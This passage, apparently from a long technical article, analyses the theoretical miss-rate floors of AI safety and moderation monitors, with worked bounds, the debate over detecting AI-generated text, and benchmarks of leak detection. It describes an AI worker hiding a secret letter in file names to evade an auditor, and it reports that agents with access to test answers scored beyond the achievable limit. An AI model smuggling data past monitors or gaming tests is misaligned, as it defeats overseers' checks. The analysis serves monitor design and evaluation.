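β ≥ 1 − (α·e^D)^((λ−1)/λ).

It holds for every λ above 1, so we can use whichever gives the highest floor.

This is Scrivens's inequality with the roles exchanged. Scrivens's gate must rarely accept an unsafe change, while a moderation monitor must rarely flag a benign message, so "accept" becomes "flag" and "unsafe" becomes "benign". *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) states the bound directly for the two error rates, along with the version that treats "pass" as "accept". That second version is much weaker here, with floors of only 10% at α = 1% and 13% at α = 0.05%.

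For equal-variance Gaussians two standard deviations apart, D is 2λ. The best order λ is about 1.5 at α = 1%, which gives a miss-rate floor of 41.5%, and about 1.9 at α = 0.05%, which gives 83.5%. At α = 1% the bound allows a detection rate of up to 58.5%, but the best monitor reaches 37.2%. Scrivens reports a similar gap in tests on non-Gaussian distributions, where the best classifier reached between 28% and 70% of the maximum detection rate allowed by the bound.

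Bruno and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. For a given order, it amounts to keeping the part of the sum that comes from unflagged messages, which the proof above discards. This raises the lower bound on the miss rate to about 45% at α = 1% but barely changes it at α = 0.05%.

At higher false-alarm rates, BC gives the better floor, and for these Gaussians the two simple bounds cross at an α of about 2.5%. All the floors are valid, so the highest is the tightest. Mullhaupt and Peng find similar crossings between other bounds for Gaussians that share a centre but differ in spread.

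Using the Hölder–Rényi bound also requires more knowledge. If even one feature value occurs in harmful messages and never in benign ones, as with the giveaway phrase, D is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Such a phrase would barely change BC if it appeared in 0.1% of harmful messages. To rely on the Rényi bound, one has to show that no such phrase exists, or at least that its benign uses are frequent enough to keep D small. The answer depends on rare benign messages, and samples contain few of them.

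### Refuting a claimed overlap

Putting the measured α and β of one monitor into the right-hand side of the inequality also gives an upper bound on BC.

Suppose somebody claims that the benign and harmful messages on a platform have a BC of 0.9. If that were true, every monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% would miss at least 72.6% of the harmful ones. If a monitor with that false-alarm rate misses only 20%, the BC can be at most √(0.01·0.8) + √(0.99·0.2), or 0.534, so the claim is false. This check requires only the monitor's two error rates, not knowledge of how the monitor works or how the claimant estimated the overlap.

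Because BC is capped at 0.534, the formula also can't give a floor above 25.7% at α = 0.1%, or above 28.6% at any α.

Each threshold gives an upper bound on BC, and the lowest bound is the most informative. For the Gaussians above, the best monitor's results at α = 1% give a bound of 0.85, and moving the threshold to midway between the means lowers it to 0.73. The true value is 0.607. Such a gap is normal because reducing a score to a verdict discards information.

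Measured rates have sampling error, so the cap has to allow for it. If the 1% and 20% came from 20 false alarms among 2,000 benign items and 200 misses among 1,000 harmful ones, the upper ends of the usual 95% confidence intervals are about 1.5% and 22.6%. With those rates, the cap rises from 0.534 to about 0.58, which still rules out 0.9.

A refutation must also use the same messages and the same definition of harm as the claim, and the monitor must not read any features the claim leaves out. If the claim is about text alone but the monitor also reads the account history, its results cap the BC of text and history together, and the BC of the text alone could still be 0.9. The monitor can read fewer features than the claim covers, because adding features can't increase the BC. Poor results don't refute the claim, since even a coin toss caps the BC at 1, its maximum possible value.

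### Several messages from the same source

So far the monitor has classified one message at a time. With n independent messages from the same source, BC becomes BCⁿ, as it did for the words in a post, and the lower bound on the miss rate falls quickly as n grows. The table shows this for the same Gaussians at α = 1%.

| Number of messages | BCⁿ | Floor from BC | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
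| 1 | 0.607 | 27.5% | 62.8% |
| 2 | 0.368 | 7.5% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 0.223 | 1.6% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0% | 1.6% |

The floor on the miss rate falls to zero once BCⁿ drops to √α. This takes more messages when each one carries a weaker signal. If each message has a BC of 0.95, the floor at α = 1% stays above zero for the first 44 messages.

BC also bounds the number of messages a monitor needs. Reaching α = 1% and β = 10% requires BCⁿ to be 0.41 or lower, so with a BC of 0.95 per message, any monitor needs at least 18 messages. The upper bound β ≤ BC²ⁿ/(4α), which Mullhaupt and Peng derive from Chernoff's work, shows that 54 messages are always enough. The minimum number needed is between 18 and 54, depending on the shapes of the distributions.

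### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

The best-known argument about overlap and repeated observations concerns detectors of text written by language models. In this setting, AI-written text corresponds to the harmful class, so a miss is an AI-written text that the detector classifies as human-written.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that no detector can have an AUROC above ½ + TV − ½TV². The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The limit follows from averaging the inequality β ≥ 1 − α − TV over all false-alarm rates, without letting β drop below zero. If TV is 0.1, the AUROC is at most 59.5%, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate misses at least 89% of AI texts. They expect detection to get harder, because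 better models, or models trained to imitate a particular group of people, could bring TV closer to zero.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but conclude that detection is still possible for any TV above zero, given enough text. They find that the number of samples required grows like 1/TV². Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. A detector can collect many of the account's posts, and if these are independent, the TV between whole collections of human and bot posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

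A calculation with BC shows that the two results are compatible. If TV is 0.1, BC is at most √(1 − 0.1²), or 0.995. By the upper bound above, 550 independent posts are then enough for a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. So for the same pair of distributions, the best detector with a 1% false-alarm rate misses at least 89% of AI texts when it reads one post and at most 10% when it reads 550.

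Some pairs need far fewer posts. Suppose 90% of AI posts look exactly like human ones, the other 10% have features that human posts never have, and the reverse holds for human posts. TV is again 0.1, but 21 posts are enough. So the 1/TV² rule is better understood as a worst case than as a requirement for every pair.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran experiments on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. With longer passages, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 50% to 90%. In another test, a simple classifier went from 73% on single passages to 97% on pairs from the same source. If 73% had been the best possible result for one passage, two independent passages could have reached at most about 96%, so some of the gain probably reflects a single-passage classifier that was well short of optimal. The general trend is convincing, but these figures don't measure how fast unavoidable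 error shrinks.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the reply's main objection, that the original theorem leaves out text length and the number of texts a detector can collect. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the impossibility side and treats detection as working only until models match human writing closely enough. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that both 2023 results assume known distributions and that the reply also assumes many independent samples, neither of which a teacher with one essay has.

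Schnell sees no contradiction between the two sides, since one is about what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other is about how much a detector can gain from more evidence while they still differ. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but whether its error goes to zero depends on further assumptions. Schnell's more serious objection is that there is no single distribution of human writing. In one study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. In another, detectors built for a single standardised exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. We can therefore infer little about one of these populations from a TV or BC measured on the other.

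### Why one account's messages are not independent

We can multiply BC across messages only if, once we know the account's class, one message doesn't help us predict the next. Real accounts rarely meet this condition, because people return to the same topics, keep the same style and reply to what somebody just wrote, and spammers paste the same text repeatedly. If a hundred messages are identical copies, they carry only as much information as one, and BC stays at its single-message value.

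Chakraborty and colleagues do consider dependence. In their model, each new sample is partly predictable from the average of the earlier ones, and texts divide into topics that are independent of one another. Stronger dependence within topics raises the number of samples required, but detection remains possible for any TV above zero. This result requires new, independent topics to keep arriving, which may never happen with an account that posts about only one topic.

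Lasting differences between people are a harder problem, because more text does not average them out. Suppose that 5% of benign accounts belong to toxicologists, crime novelists and others whose messages have the same distribution as those of harmful accounts, and that a long history identifies every other benign account perfectly. An operator who can flag only 1% of benign accounts can flag only a fifth of these look-alikes. Harmful accounts are indistinguishable from the look-alikes, so the monitor also catches only a fifth of the harmful accounts and misses 80%, even with an unlimited history.

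BC gives a weak bound in this case. It settles at √0.05, or about 0.22, which gives a miss-rate floor of only 1.6% at α = 1%. The Hölder–Rényi bound is much tighter. No history is more than 20 times as common among harmful accounts as among benign ones, so the detection rate is at most 20 × 1% = 20%. As λ grows, the Hölder–Rényi floor approaches the exact minimum miss rate of 80%.

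## Which monitors the floor applies to

An unlimited message history did not help the monitor tell toxicologists and novelists from harmful accounts, because the two groups' messages had the same distribution. Confirmation from an employer might have helped, so the claim that overlap limits "any monitor" is too broad. The floor applies to every monitor, human or automatic, that reads only the features whose BC we know or anything computed from them.

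### Why processing can't reduce the overlap

Suppose a monitor reads not the feature value x but something computed from it, y = f(x), such as a summary or a score. Several values of x may give the same y. If G is the group of x values that give one particular y, then y has probability P0(G) among benign messages and P1(G) among harmful ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

sum over G of √(P0·P1) ≤ √(P0(G)·P1(G)).

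Summing over all values of y gives the BC of x on the left and the BC of y on the right, so compressing the input can raise BC but never lower it. The last section used the special case with two groups, "flag" and "pass".

In the word-list example, merging "low" and "middle" raises BC from 0.729 to 0.784. Merging "low" and "high" raises it to 1, because 80% of each class then has the merged value, so the feature carries no information about the class.

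A reversible f leaves BC unchanged, because BC can't fall when we apply f or when we undo it. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves this for a broad class of measures of difference between distributions. Irreversibly merging a group of values also leaves BC unchanged if P1/P0 is the same for every value in the group, because the inequality above is then an equality. The ratio P1/P0, a single number, therefore has the same BC as the whole message. According to *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025), it is also the most compressed feature with this property, provided the two distributions cover the same values.

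Language models often choose their output partly at random, so the proof has to cover random processing too. Let A(y|x) be the probability that input x leads to output y. The pair (x, y) then has probability P0(x)·A(y|x) among benign messages and P1(x)·A(y|x) among harmful ones, and the square root of the product of these two probabilities is A(y|x)·√(P0(x)·P1(x)). For each x, A(y|x) adds up to 1 over all y, so the pair has the same BC as x alone. A monitor that sees only y has lost x from the pair, and this loss cannot lower BC. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove the corresponding result for every order of the Rényi divergence, so the Hölder–Rényi floor carries over to processed features.

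The result holds in only one direction, so a floor for a summary doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the full text. For example, when "low" and "high" are merged, BC is 1 and the floor on the miss rate at α = 10% is 90%, but a monitor that reads the original score misses only 30%.

### Capability and information

The floor applies even to a capable language model with a great deal of knowledge that isn't in the message. That knowledge is the same whoever sent the message, so the model's verdict still depends only on the message and chance. The floor also applies to a larger model, a longer chain of reasoning, a vote among several models, or a human expert who sees only the text.

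Xu tested this on cases where a single transcript contains no evidence of a leak. Language models told to imagine a second run of the system and compare it with the first had a balanced accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as guessing. When the system actually reran the request with another customer's data changed, and the models received both results with a rule for comparing them, accuracy was 90.0%. Only the real run gave the models new information, because the imagined run was a function of the transcript.

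By the same reasoning, a monitor that asks the sender a follow-up question does read more than the message, because the answer comes from the sender. Searching the web for the message's words adds nothing if the results are the same for every sender.

Whether the floor for filters that read only the prompt also applies to a filter that reads the chatbot's reply depends on what "harmful" describes. If it describes the sender's intent, and the chatbot sees only the prompt, then the reply is a random function of the prompt, and reading both gives no more information about intent than reading the prompt alone. If it describes the reply itself, the same prompt can lead to a harmful reply one time and a harmless one the next, so a filter that reads the reply can do better than any filter that reads only the prompt.

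### Do a model's activations contain more than the text?

Activations are computed from the prompt, so their BC can't be lower than the prompt's, but it can equal it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in decoder-only transformers, a standard design for chat models, different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They searched for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, making about 5 billion comparisons, and found none in any model or layer they tested. Their recovery algorithm also reconstructed 100 test prompts without error from one layer of GPT-2, a small model.

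The exact activations therefore have the same BC as the prompt. They can't separate a virology student from a would-be pathogen builder who types the same sentence, because identical prompts give identical activations. (If the model also sees the account's earlier conversations, the activations can reflect those too, and the relevant BC is that of everything the model has read.)

The proof treats activations as real numbers, but actual models store them with limited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) raises this caveat when it extends the argument to a model's output probabilities. The search for exceptions suggests that rounding matters little for whole activation vectors. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts had activations 0.001 apart, a thousand times the distance that Nikolaou and colleagues counted as a collision.

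But many monitors use a compressed version of the activations, and compression can add overlap. Training also matters. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* compares detectors on six models. A simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, while a method trained only on safe examples had 0.76 to 0.94. Both used activations from the same models, so overlap in the activations can't explain the lower scores.

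### Two useless signals that are perfect together

Suppose a support chatbot serves two customers, A and B, and a reply is harmful if it shows one customer's record to the other. Within each class, harmful or harmless, all possible combinations of customer and record are equally likely.

| Record shown | Customer asking | P0 (benign) | P1 (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 0.5 |
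| B | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0 |

A monitor given only the record gets A's record half the time in both classes, so BC is 1 and it can do no better than chance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it misses 99% of the leaks. The same is true of a monitor given only the requester's identity. But no combination of the two signals occurs in both classes, so the BC for the pair is 0, and flagging every mismatch catches every leak with no false alarms.

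Multiplying the two coefficients would have given 1 instead of 0, because the signals aren't independent within each class. Once we know the class, the customer asking determines the record. Dependence made repeated messages from one account less informative, but here the two signals help distinguish the classes only because they are dependent.

High floors for separate signals therefore don't establish a floor for a monitor that combines them. A platform could show that text, account age and location each leave most harm undetectable when used alone, and a monitor that uses all three might still be perfect. Proving a floor for the combined monitor requires a BC for the joint distribution of the signals.

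### Harmful requests that look exactly like benign ones

Now suppose that a share s of harmful requests has the same distribution as benign ones, and that the rest have feature values that never occur among benign requests. On every feature value that occurs among benign requests, P1 = s·P0. BC is therefore the sum of √(P0·s·P0), which is √s.

With no false alarms allowed, a monitor can catch everything except the look-alikes, so the lowest possible miss rate is s. The floor at α = 0 is BC², which also equals s, so the bound is exact here. The giveaway-phrase example in the last section is this case with s = 36.8%.

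Allowing false alarms lowers the miss rate very little. Any monitor flags the look-alikes at the same rate as benign requests, because it can't tell them apart. At a false-alarm rate of α, it therefore catches a share α of the look-alikes, and its miss rate is at least s(1 − α). The table gives the figures for s = 20%, where BC is 0.447. The last column shows the reverse case, in which 20% of benign requests have the same distribution as all the harmful ones and the other 80% are unmistakably benign.

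| False-alarm rate α | Floor from BC | Lowest miss rate, 20% of harmful requests look benign | Lowest miss rate, 20% of benign requests look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 19.8% | 95% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 19.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |

BC is the same in both situations because it is symmetric in the two classes. But an operator who can flag only 1% of benign requests would miss a fifth of the harmful requests in the first situation and nearly all of them in the second.

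The share s can also change. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* points out that people can replace an obviously harmful request with a series of ordinary-looking questions, which would raise s for any monitor that reads one question at a time.

### Does "harmful" describe the text or the sender?

So far we have taken P0 and P1 as given. In practice they depend on what makes a message harmful, and there are two quite different views of that.

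On the first view, harm is a property of the text. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, define the correct label as a function of the text and one written criterion. Their three criteria cover offensive wording, a hostile stance by the author, and usable instructions for causing harm. A text can break one criterion and not another, but once an operator has chosen the criterion, no text is both benign and harmful. P0 and P1 then don't overlap on the full text, so BC and the floor are both 0.

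Overlap can't explain misses under such a policy. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the online comments that broke the wording criterion but only 25% of those that broke the stance criterion. The labels came from fixed formulas applied to scores that GPT-4.1 gave to the text alone, so a rule applied to the text could in principle have reproduced them. Some of the labels may be wrong, since on a different dataset the stance labels agreed with the original ones only 75% of the time. Even so, the misses come from the monitor or from poor labels, not from missing information about the sender.

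The floor stays at zero only if everyone applies the criterion to a given text the same way. It can become positive if annotators disagree about identical texts, or if a dataset mixes labels from different policies.

Text-based labels can also cover dual-use requests, where the same information has good and bad uses. Two tests for such requests don't depend on who asked. *WildSEEK* (2026) gives a response its lowest dual-use score if reading it would bring a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) checks whether someone could extract dangerous knowledge from a helpful response and use it in a completely different setting.

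On the second view, harm depends on who is asking, why, or what they later do, as it did for the virology question. *Access Controls* calls such requests the grey zone, and the floor is positive for a monitor that sees only their text.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question and one of them intends harm. If the policy labels the question harmful, a monitor that blocks it makes no errors, even though it turns away 999 legitimate users. If the policy labels the question benign, a monitor that allows it makes no errors, even though the malicious user gets an answer. If the policy instead labels each request by the user's intent, blocking the question produces 999 false alarms and allowing it produces one miss.

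A text-based policy removes the floor, and it has the advantages that outsiders can check its decisions and nobody has to reveal who they are. But it doesn't solve the problem of malicious users, and a low miss rate under such a policy doesn't show that few of them get what they want. A company that wants to claim this needs to measure how often malicious users succeed, and the floor on that rate may well be positive.

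### What context costs and how much it helps

When labels depend on the sender's intent, only information that helps distinguish malicious senders from benign ones can lower the floor. An explanation typed into the chat is weak evidence, because a malicious sender can type it too. If both groups give the same explanations equally often, the Bhattacharyya coefficient doesn't change.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests handling dual-use requests either by training separate classifiers to distinguish legitimate from malicious intent or by requiring authorisation, for example as a certified cybersecurity expert. A separate classifier that reads the same text is still subject to the floor set by that text, however well it is trained. Authorisation adds a feature, so it can lower the floor.

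*Access Controls* favours verification, with stricter checks for riskier knowledge. It puts the one-off cost of an ordinary identity check at under $2 per user and estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The paper also acknowledges drawbacks that are harder to price. Linking real names to questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and certificates that aren't available in every country would shut out some legitimate researchers.

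That exclusion is itself a false-alarm rate. Suppose that, among people asking one grey-zone question, 90% of the legitimate ones and 10% of the malicious ones hold a certificate. The certificate has a BC of 0.6, compared with 1 for the text of the question. Refusing everyone without a certificate gives α = 10% and β = 10%, which is much better than guessing. But if the operator may refuse only 1% of legitimate askers, the best it can do is refuse a tenth of those without a certificate, which misses 91% of the malicious askers. The formula from the last section gives a floor of only 26.7% on the miss rate.

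Context is thus most useful when nearly all legitimate users can supply it. Making certificates easier to get would lower α, provided malicious users didn't benefit as much.

Some context doesn't exist yet when the monitor classifies a request. A person may ask a question in good faith and misuse the answer a year later, or pass it to someone who does. If "harmful" means that harm eventually follows, even complete knowledge of the sender's present intentions might leave some overlap between harmful and harmless requests, and no verification scheme could remove that part of the floor.

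### When the information is present but hard to use

A BC of 0 means that a perfect rule exists, but people may be unable to find it or may lack the computing power to run it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In information-theoretic terms, the messages reveal the opponent's plans because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing.

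*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from benign ones. Such assumptions are unproved, and some cryptographic puzzles now look less secure. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) discusses an algorithm announced by Anthropic that could in theory solve some puzzles designed to resist quantum computers, though it poses no immediate threat.

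Limits of this kind depend on the monitor's resources, so they aren't floors in the sense used here. They also explain why processing is worthwhile even though it can't reduce BC. Decrypting a message adds no information, but it lets an ordinary reader use what the message contains. Similarly, activations contain nothing about the prompt that isn't in its text, but a simple classifier may find the relevant pattern far more easily in them than in the raw characters.

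The customer-record example shows this on a small scale. We code each signal as 0 for A and 1 for B, and use a monitor that multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies one threshold. No choice of weights puts both kinds of mismatch on one side of the threshold and both kinds of match on the other, so the monitor's balanced error is at least 25%, even though BC is 0. Its error can fall to zero if we add a third feature, computed entirely from the first two, that records whether the signals match.

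## Experiments in which the overlap is known by construction

The weighted-sum monitor for customer records had a balanced error of at least 25% with a BC of 0. We knew all of this error was avoidable because we had chosen every probability. A real platform doesn't know these probabilities, so it can't tell from its miss rate alone how much of the error comes from overlap. Several researchers have therefore built artificial tasks with an overlap they set themselves and measured how far actual classifiers fall short of the best possible result.

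### Data leaks with a chosen amount of overlap

Xu's benchmark is about detecting data leaks, not harmful content. As in the customer-record example, a user asks for one item from their own record, such as a delivery address, and the assistant may state another customer's value instead. The benchmark has 40 kinds of item, each with a pool of four equally plausible values.

For each test case, Xu draws two different values from the pool and tosses a coin to decide which one belongs to the user. A clean transcript shows the user's value and a leak shows the other customer's. The coin toss makes the two values interchangeable, so P0 and P1 are identical and TV is exactly 0. To make some leaks visible, Xu draws the leaked value from the pool for a different kind of item with probability λ. For example, the assistant might give a blood group as a delivery address. No value belongs to two pools,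 so TV is exactly λ and the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½λ.

This is the look-alike case from the previous section, because a fraction 1 − λ of the leaks has the same distribution as clean transcripts. BC is therefore √(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 75%, and a monitor with no false alarms must miss at least half of the leaks.

Xu tested nine language models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. At TV = 0 they scored about 50%, which is chance and the best any monitor can do. At TV = 1, a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right pool scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Some of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict on every transcript. Xu found no sign that capability helped, but a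 sample of nine models could reveal only a strong relationship.

Xu gave seven of the models an extra instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the item requested. At TV = 1, their mean score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. At TV = 0, it went from 50.3% to 49.2%, remaining at chance as the limit requires.

Some of the 25-point gain may have come from the models learning what the benchmark counts as a leak, and not only from the instruction directing their attention. The original prompt only asked whether the session was safe to release, while the new one also explained that a value of the wrong kind came from another customer. Without knowing this, a model that saw a blood group in place of an address could reasonably have taken it for a harmless glitch. Xu has no explanation for the 16 points that remain.

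### Splitting the error into three parts

Xu also ran a control in which every leak showed one designated value from the right pool and clean transcripts never showed it. TV was again 1, so a perfect rule existed, but applying it required knowing which value Xu had designated. The models scored 49.8%, and the pool-checking program also did no better than chance.

The three-part split of the balanced error from the first section gives a different diagnosis for each test. The "knowledge" part here is the error that results from knowing what kind of value suits each item but not which values Xu's program picks.

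| Test | TV | Mean balanced accuracy | Irreducible error | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked value interchangeable with the user's | 0 | 50.6% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| Leaked value of the wrong kind | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |
| Leaked value designated in advance | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | 0.2 points |

The models' error rates are close to chance in the first and third tests, but that error rate is the lowest possible only in the first. A code word known only to a closed group would put a content moderator in the same position as the models in the third test, because the text contains evidence that nobody outside the group can read.

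The split between knowledge and utilisation depends on what information we assume the monitors have. If they lacked the information that a value of the wrong kind signals a leak, some of the 39.1 points counted under utilisation would count under knowledge instead.

Longer transcripts did not improve accuracy when the text carried no information about the class. Xu lengthened the transcripts from 2 to 64 turns at TV = 0, and mean accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. When allowed to answer that they could not verify the session, the models did so only 12.6% of the time, although no verdict could beat guessing.

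Extra information alone was not enough either. Given the results of a real second run, the models averaged 65.8% without a rule for comparing the two runs and 90.0% with one. Given the user's true stored value, six models averaged 68.2% without a rule and 100% with one.

The choice of rule matters too, because a chatbot may reword its reply between runs and may leak something the user never asked for. Comparing only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

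### A giveaway in the first version

In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two leading language models whether a single transcript could reveal the leak. Both models approved all 40 items. A count showed that the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one in 25 of the 28 pairs where a comparison made sense. An imbalance that large would happen by chance about once in 37,000 tries.

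TV was therefore above 0, so the supposed limit of 50% was wrong. Rebuilding the benchmark with coin tosses overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, models with access to the true stored value had seemed to reach 90%, but without the size clue they reached only the 68.2% reported above.

The same thing could easily happen with a claimed floor for harmful content. A small regularity that nobody has noticed can lower the true floor, and reviewers may agree that two sets of messages look alike even when their distributions differ.

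### An audit with a low error rate and many misses

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes another safety task with a known Bayes error. An AI worker files confidential reports under names that other AI agents can read, and each name contains 16 letters that the worker generates. In half the cases, the worker smuggles out a secret letter by writing it at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor sees the name, the report type and either the secret letter or a range of letters that contains it. An innocent name can have the secret letter at that position by chance, so even a perfect auditor makes errors.

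Dai and colleagues report the Bayes errors in the table below. The other columns follow from the rules of the task.

| What the auditor knows about the secret letter | BC | Floor on overall error from BC | Bayes error | Miss-rate floor from BC at α = 1% | Lowest possible miss rate at α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact letter | 0.196 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 74% |
| A range of up to 4 letters | 0.383 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 90% |
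| A range of up to 8 letters | 0.533 | 7.7% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 91% |

With the exact letter, the best auditor flags every match. It catches every transfer and wrongly flags 1 in 26 innocent names, so its overall error is 1.9%. If the operator accepts false alarms on at most 1% of innocent names, the auditor can flag only about a quarter of the matches and misses 74% of the transfers. BC gives almost no indication of this high miss rate. Some innocent cases here look exactly like all the guilty ones, and the last section found that the BC floor is weakest in that situation.

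A classifier can reach the limit on this task. Dai and colleagues gave an AI coding agent 50 labelled examples with the exact letter visible, and in one run it worked out the positional rule. Its program agreed with the best possible verdict on all 500 test cases, so all its errors came from overlap.

Other agents had access to the test answers and scored 100%, which is better than the Bayes error allows. One program contained a list of eleven innocent names with accidental matches. When scored against the true probabilities instead of the recorded answers, it was 96.2% accurate, while the best possible accuracy was 98.2%. A monitor with an error rate below a claimed minimum therefore disproves that minimum only if the monitor hasn't seen the answers.

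### Generated images with a known Bayes error

Theisen, Wang and colleagues had used this approach on images several years earlier, in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021). They trained normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random Gaussian numbers into images through a reversible map. A reversible map changes neither the Bayes error nor BC, so the error they computed for the Gaussians also held for the images.

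Theisen and colleagues could also make the task harder by widening the Gaussians, which increases the overlap. They trained classifiers on 60,000 generated images of handwritten digits or clothing. The classifiers' error was close to the Bayes error on the easy versions, but the gap widened as the classes overlapped more. For one version of the clothing images, they compared four designs, from a simple linear classifier to a Wide-ResNet, then among the best available. The newer designs had lower error, but the Wide-ResNet's error was still well above the Bayes error.

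The Bayes errors calculated for generated images did not apply to real ones. On six of the eleven datasets, existing classifiers had a lower error on the real images than the Bayes error of the generated versions. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the flow's Bayes error was 2.46%, but a real classifier had reached 0.3%. The calculation was accurate for the flow's images, but the flow did not model the real photographs closely enough for its Bayes error to be a lower limit on the error for them.

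Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, repeated the experiment with newer flows. The Bayes error was 0.23% for generated faces of cats, dogs and wild animals. Five types of classifier trained on 50,000 images had errors of 2.0% to 3.0%, roughly nine to thirteen times the Bayes error. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the gap to short training.

Their results also show why a classifier that stops improving with more data is poor evidence that the lowest possible error has been reached. They measured how far each classifier's probabilities were from the true ones, on a scale where 0 is perfect. A vision transformer scored 0.117 with both 10,000 and 40,000 training images. A ResNet trained on the same 40,000 images scored 0.026, so the transformer had not learned everything it could have from them.

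### Gates for systems that modify themselves

Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tests the gates for self-modification mentioned in the first section. Accepting an unsafe change counts as a miss, and rejecting a safe one counts as a false alarm. The main test system is a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Eighteen classifier set-ups failed on this system, and five types of classifier failed on each of three other simulated robots.

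A gate has "failed" here unless it accepts a finite expected number of unsafe changes and an unlimited number of safe ones over an endless series of proposals. Any gate with a constant miss rate above zero fails, even if it misses only one unsafe change in a million, so we can infer little from this result about how good a single decision can be.

Another test used artificial Gaussian data with 50 features and a known distance between the means. The table converts the best classifier's results into the terms used here and adds the exact optimum and the BC floor.

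| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced error | Lowest possible balanced error | Floor from BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| 1.0 | 28.4% | 34.7% | 31.6% | 30.9% | 26.5% |
| 1.5 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| 2.0 | 18.5% | 13.6% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 10.2% |

Nearly all of the error in this test comes from overlap. At a distance of 1.5, the measured error is slightly below the optimum, presumably because of sampling error. The classifiers had 1,000 training examples from simple distributions, and the set-ups included the theoretically optimal test, so a result close to the optimum is unsurprising. Xu's models, by contrast, had only a prompt.

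The robot tests are harder to interpret. A deterministic simulation labels each controller safe or unsafe, so the same parameters always get the same label. The two classes therefore don't overlap for a gate that reads all 240 parameters, so BC is 0 and a perfect rule exists. Classifiers that read all the parameters still failed, including a deep network with 100% accuracy on its training data. Their failure must have a cause other than overlap, possibly too little data or a complicated boundary between safe and unsafe controllers.

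Other gates use only 13 summary numbers, such as the average parameter. Scrivens's theory does assume a reduced feature set like this, and with so much information discarded the overlap may well be real, but the experiments don't measure it. For the three other robots, the companion paper reports that the means of safe and unsafe changes are 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. If the two groups were Gaussian with equal variances, even the larger distance would imply a balanced error of at least 48%. But the groups need not be Gaussian, and they could have the same mean without overlapping, for example if all safe controllers lay inside a sphere and all unsafe ones outside it.

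The paper's proposed alternative relies on a similar shape, accepting a change only if the new parameters stay within a calculated distance of a controller already shown to be safe. In 500 steps on the 240-parameter system, it accepted every proposal and let no unsafe change through. But those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers were tested on, and at the original size it would have accepted almost nothing. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how well the two kinds of gate would do on the same changes.

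### The same score with different causes

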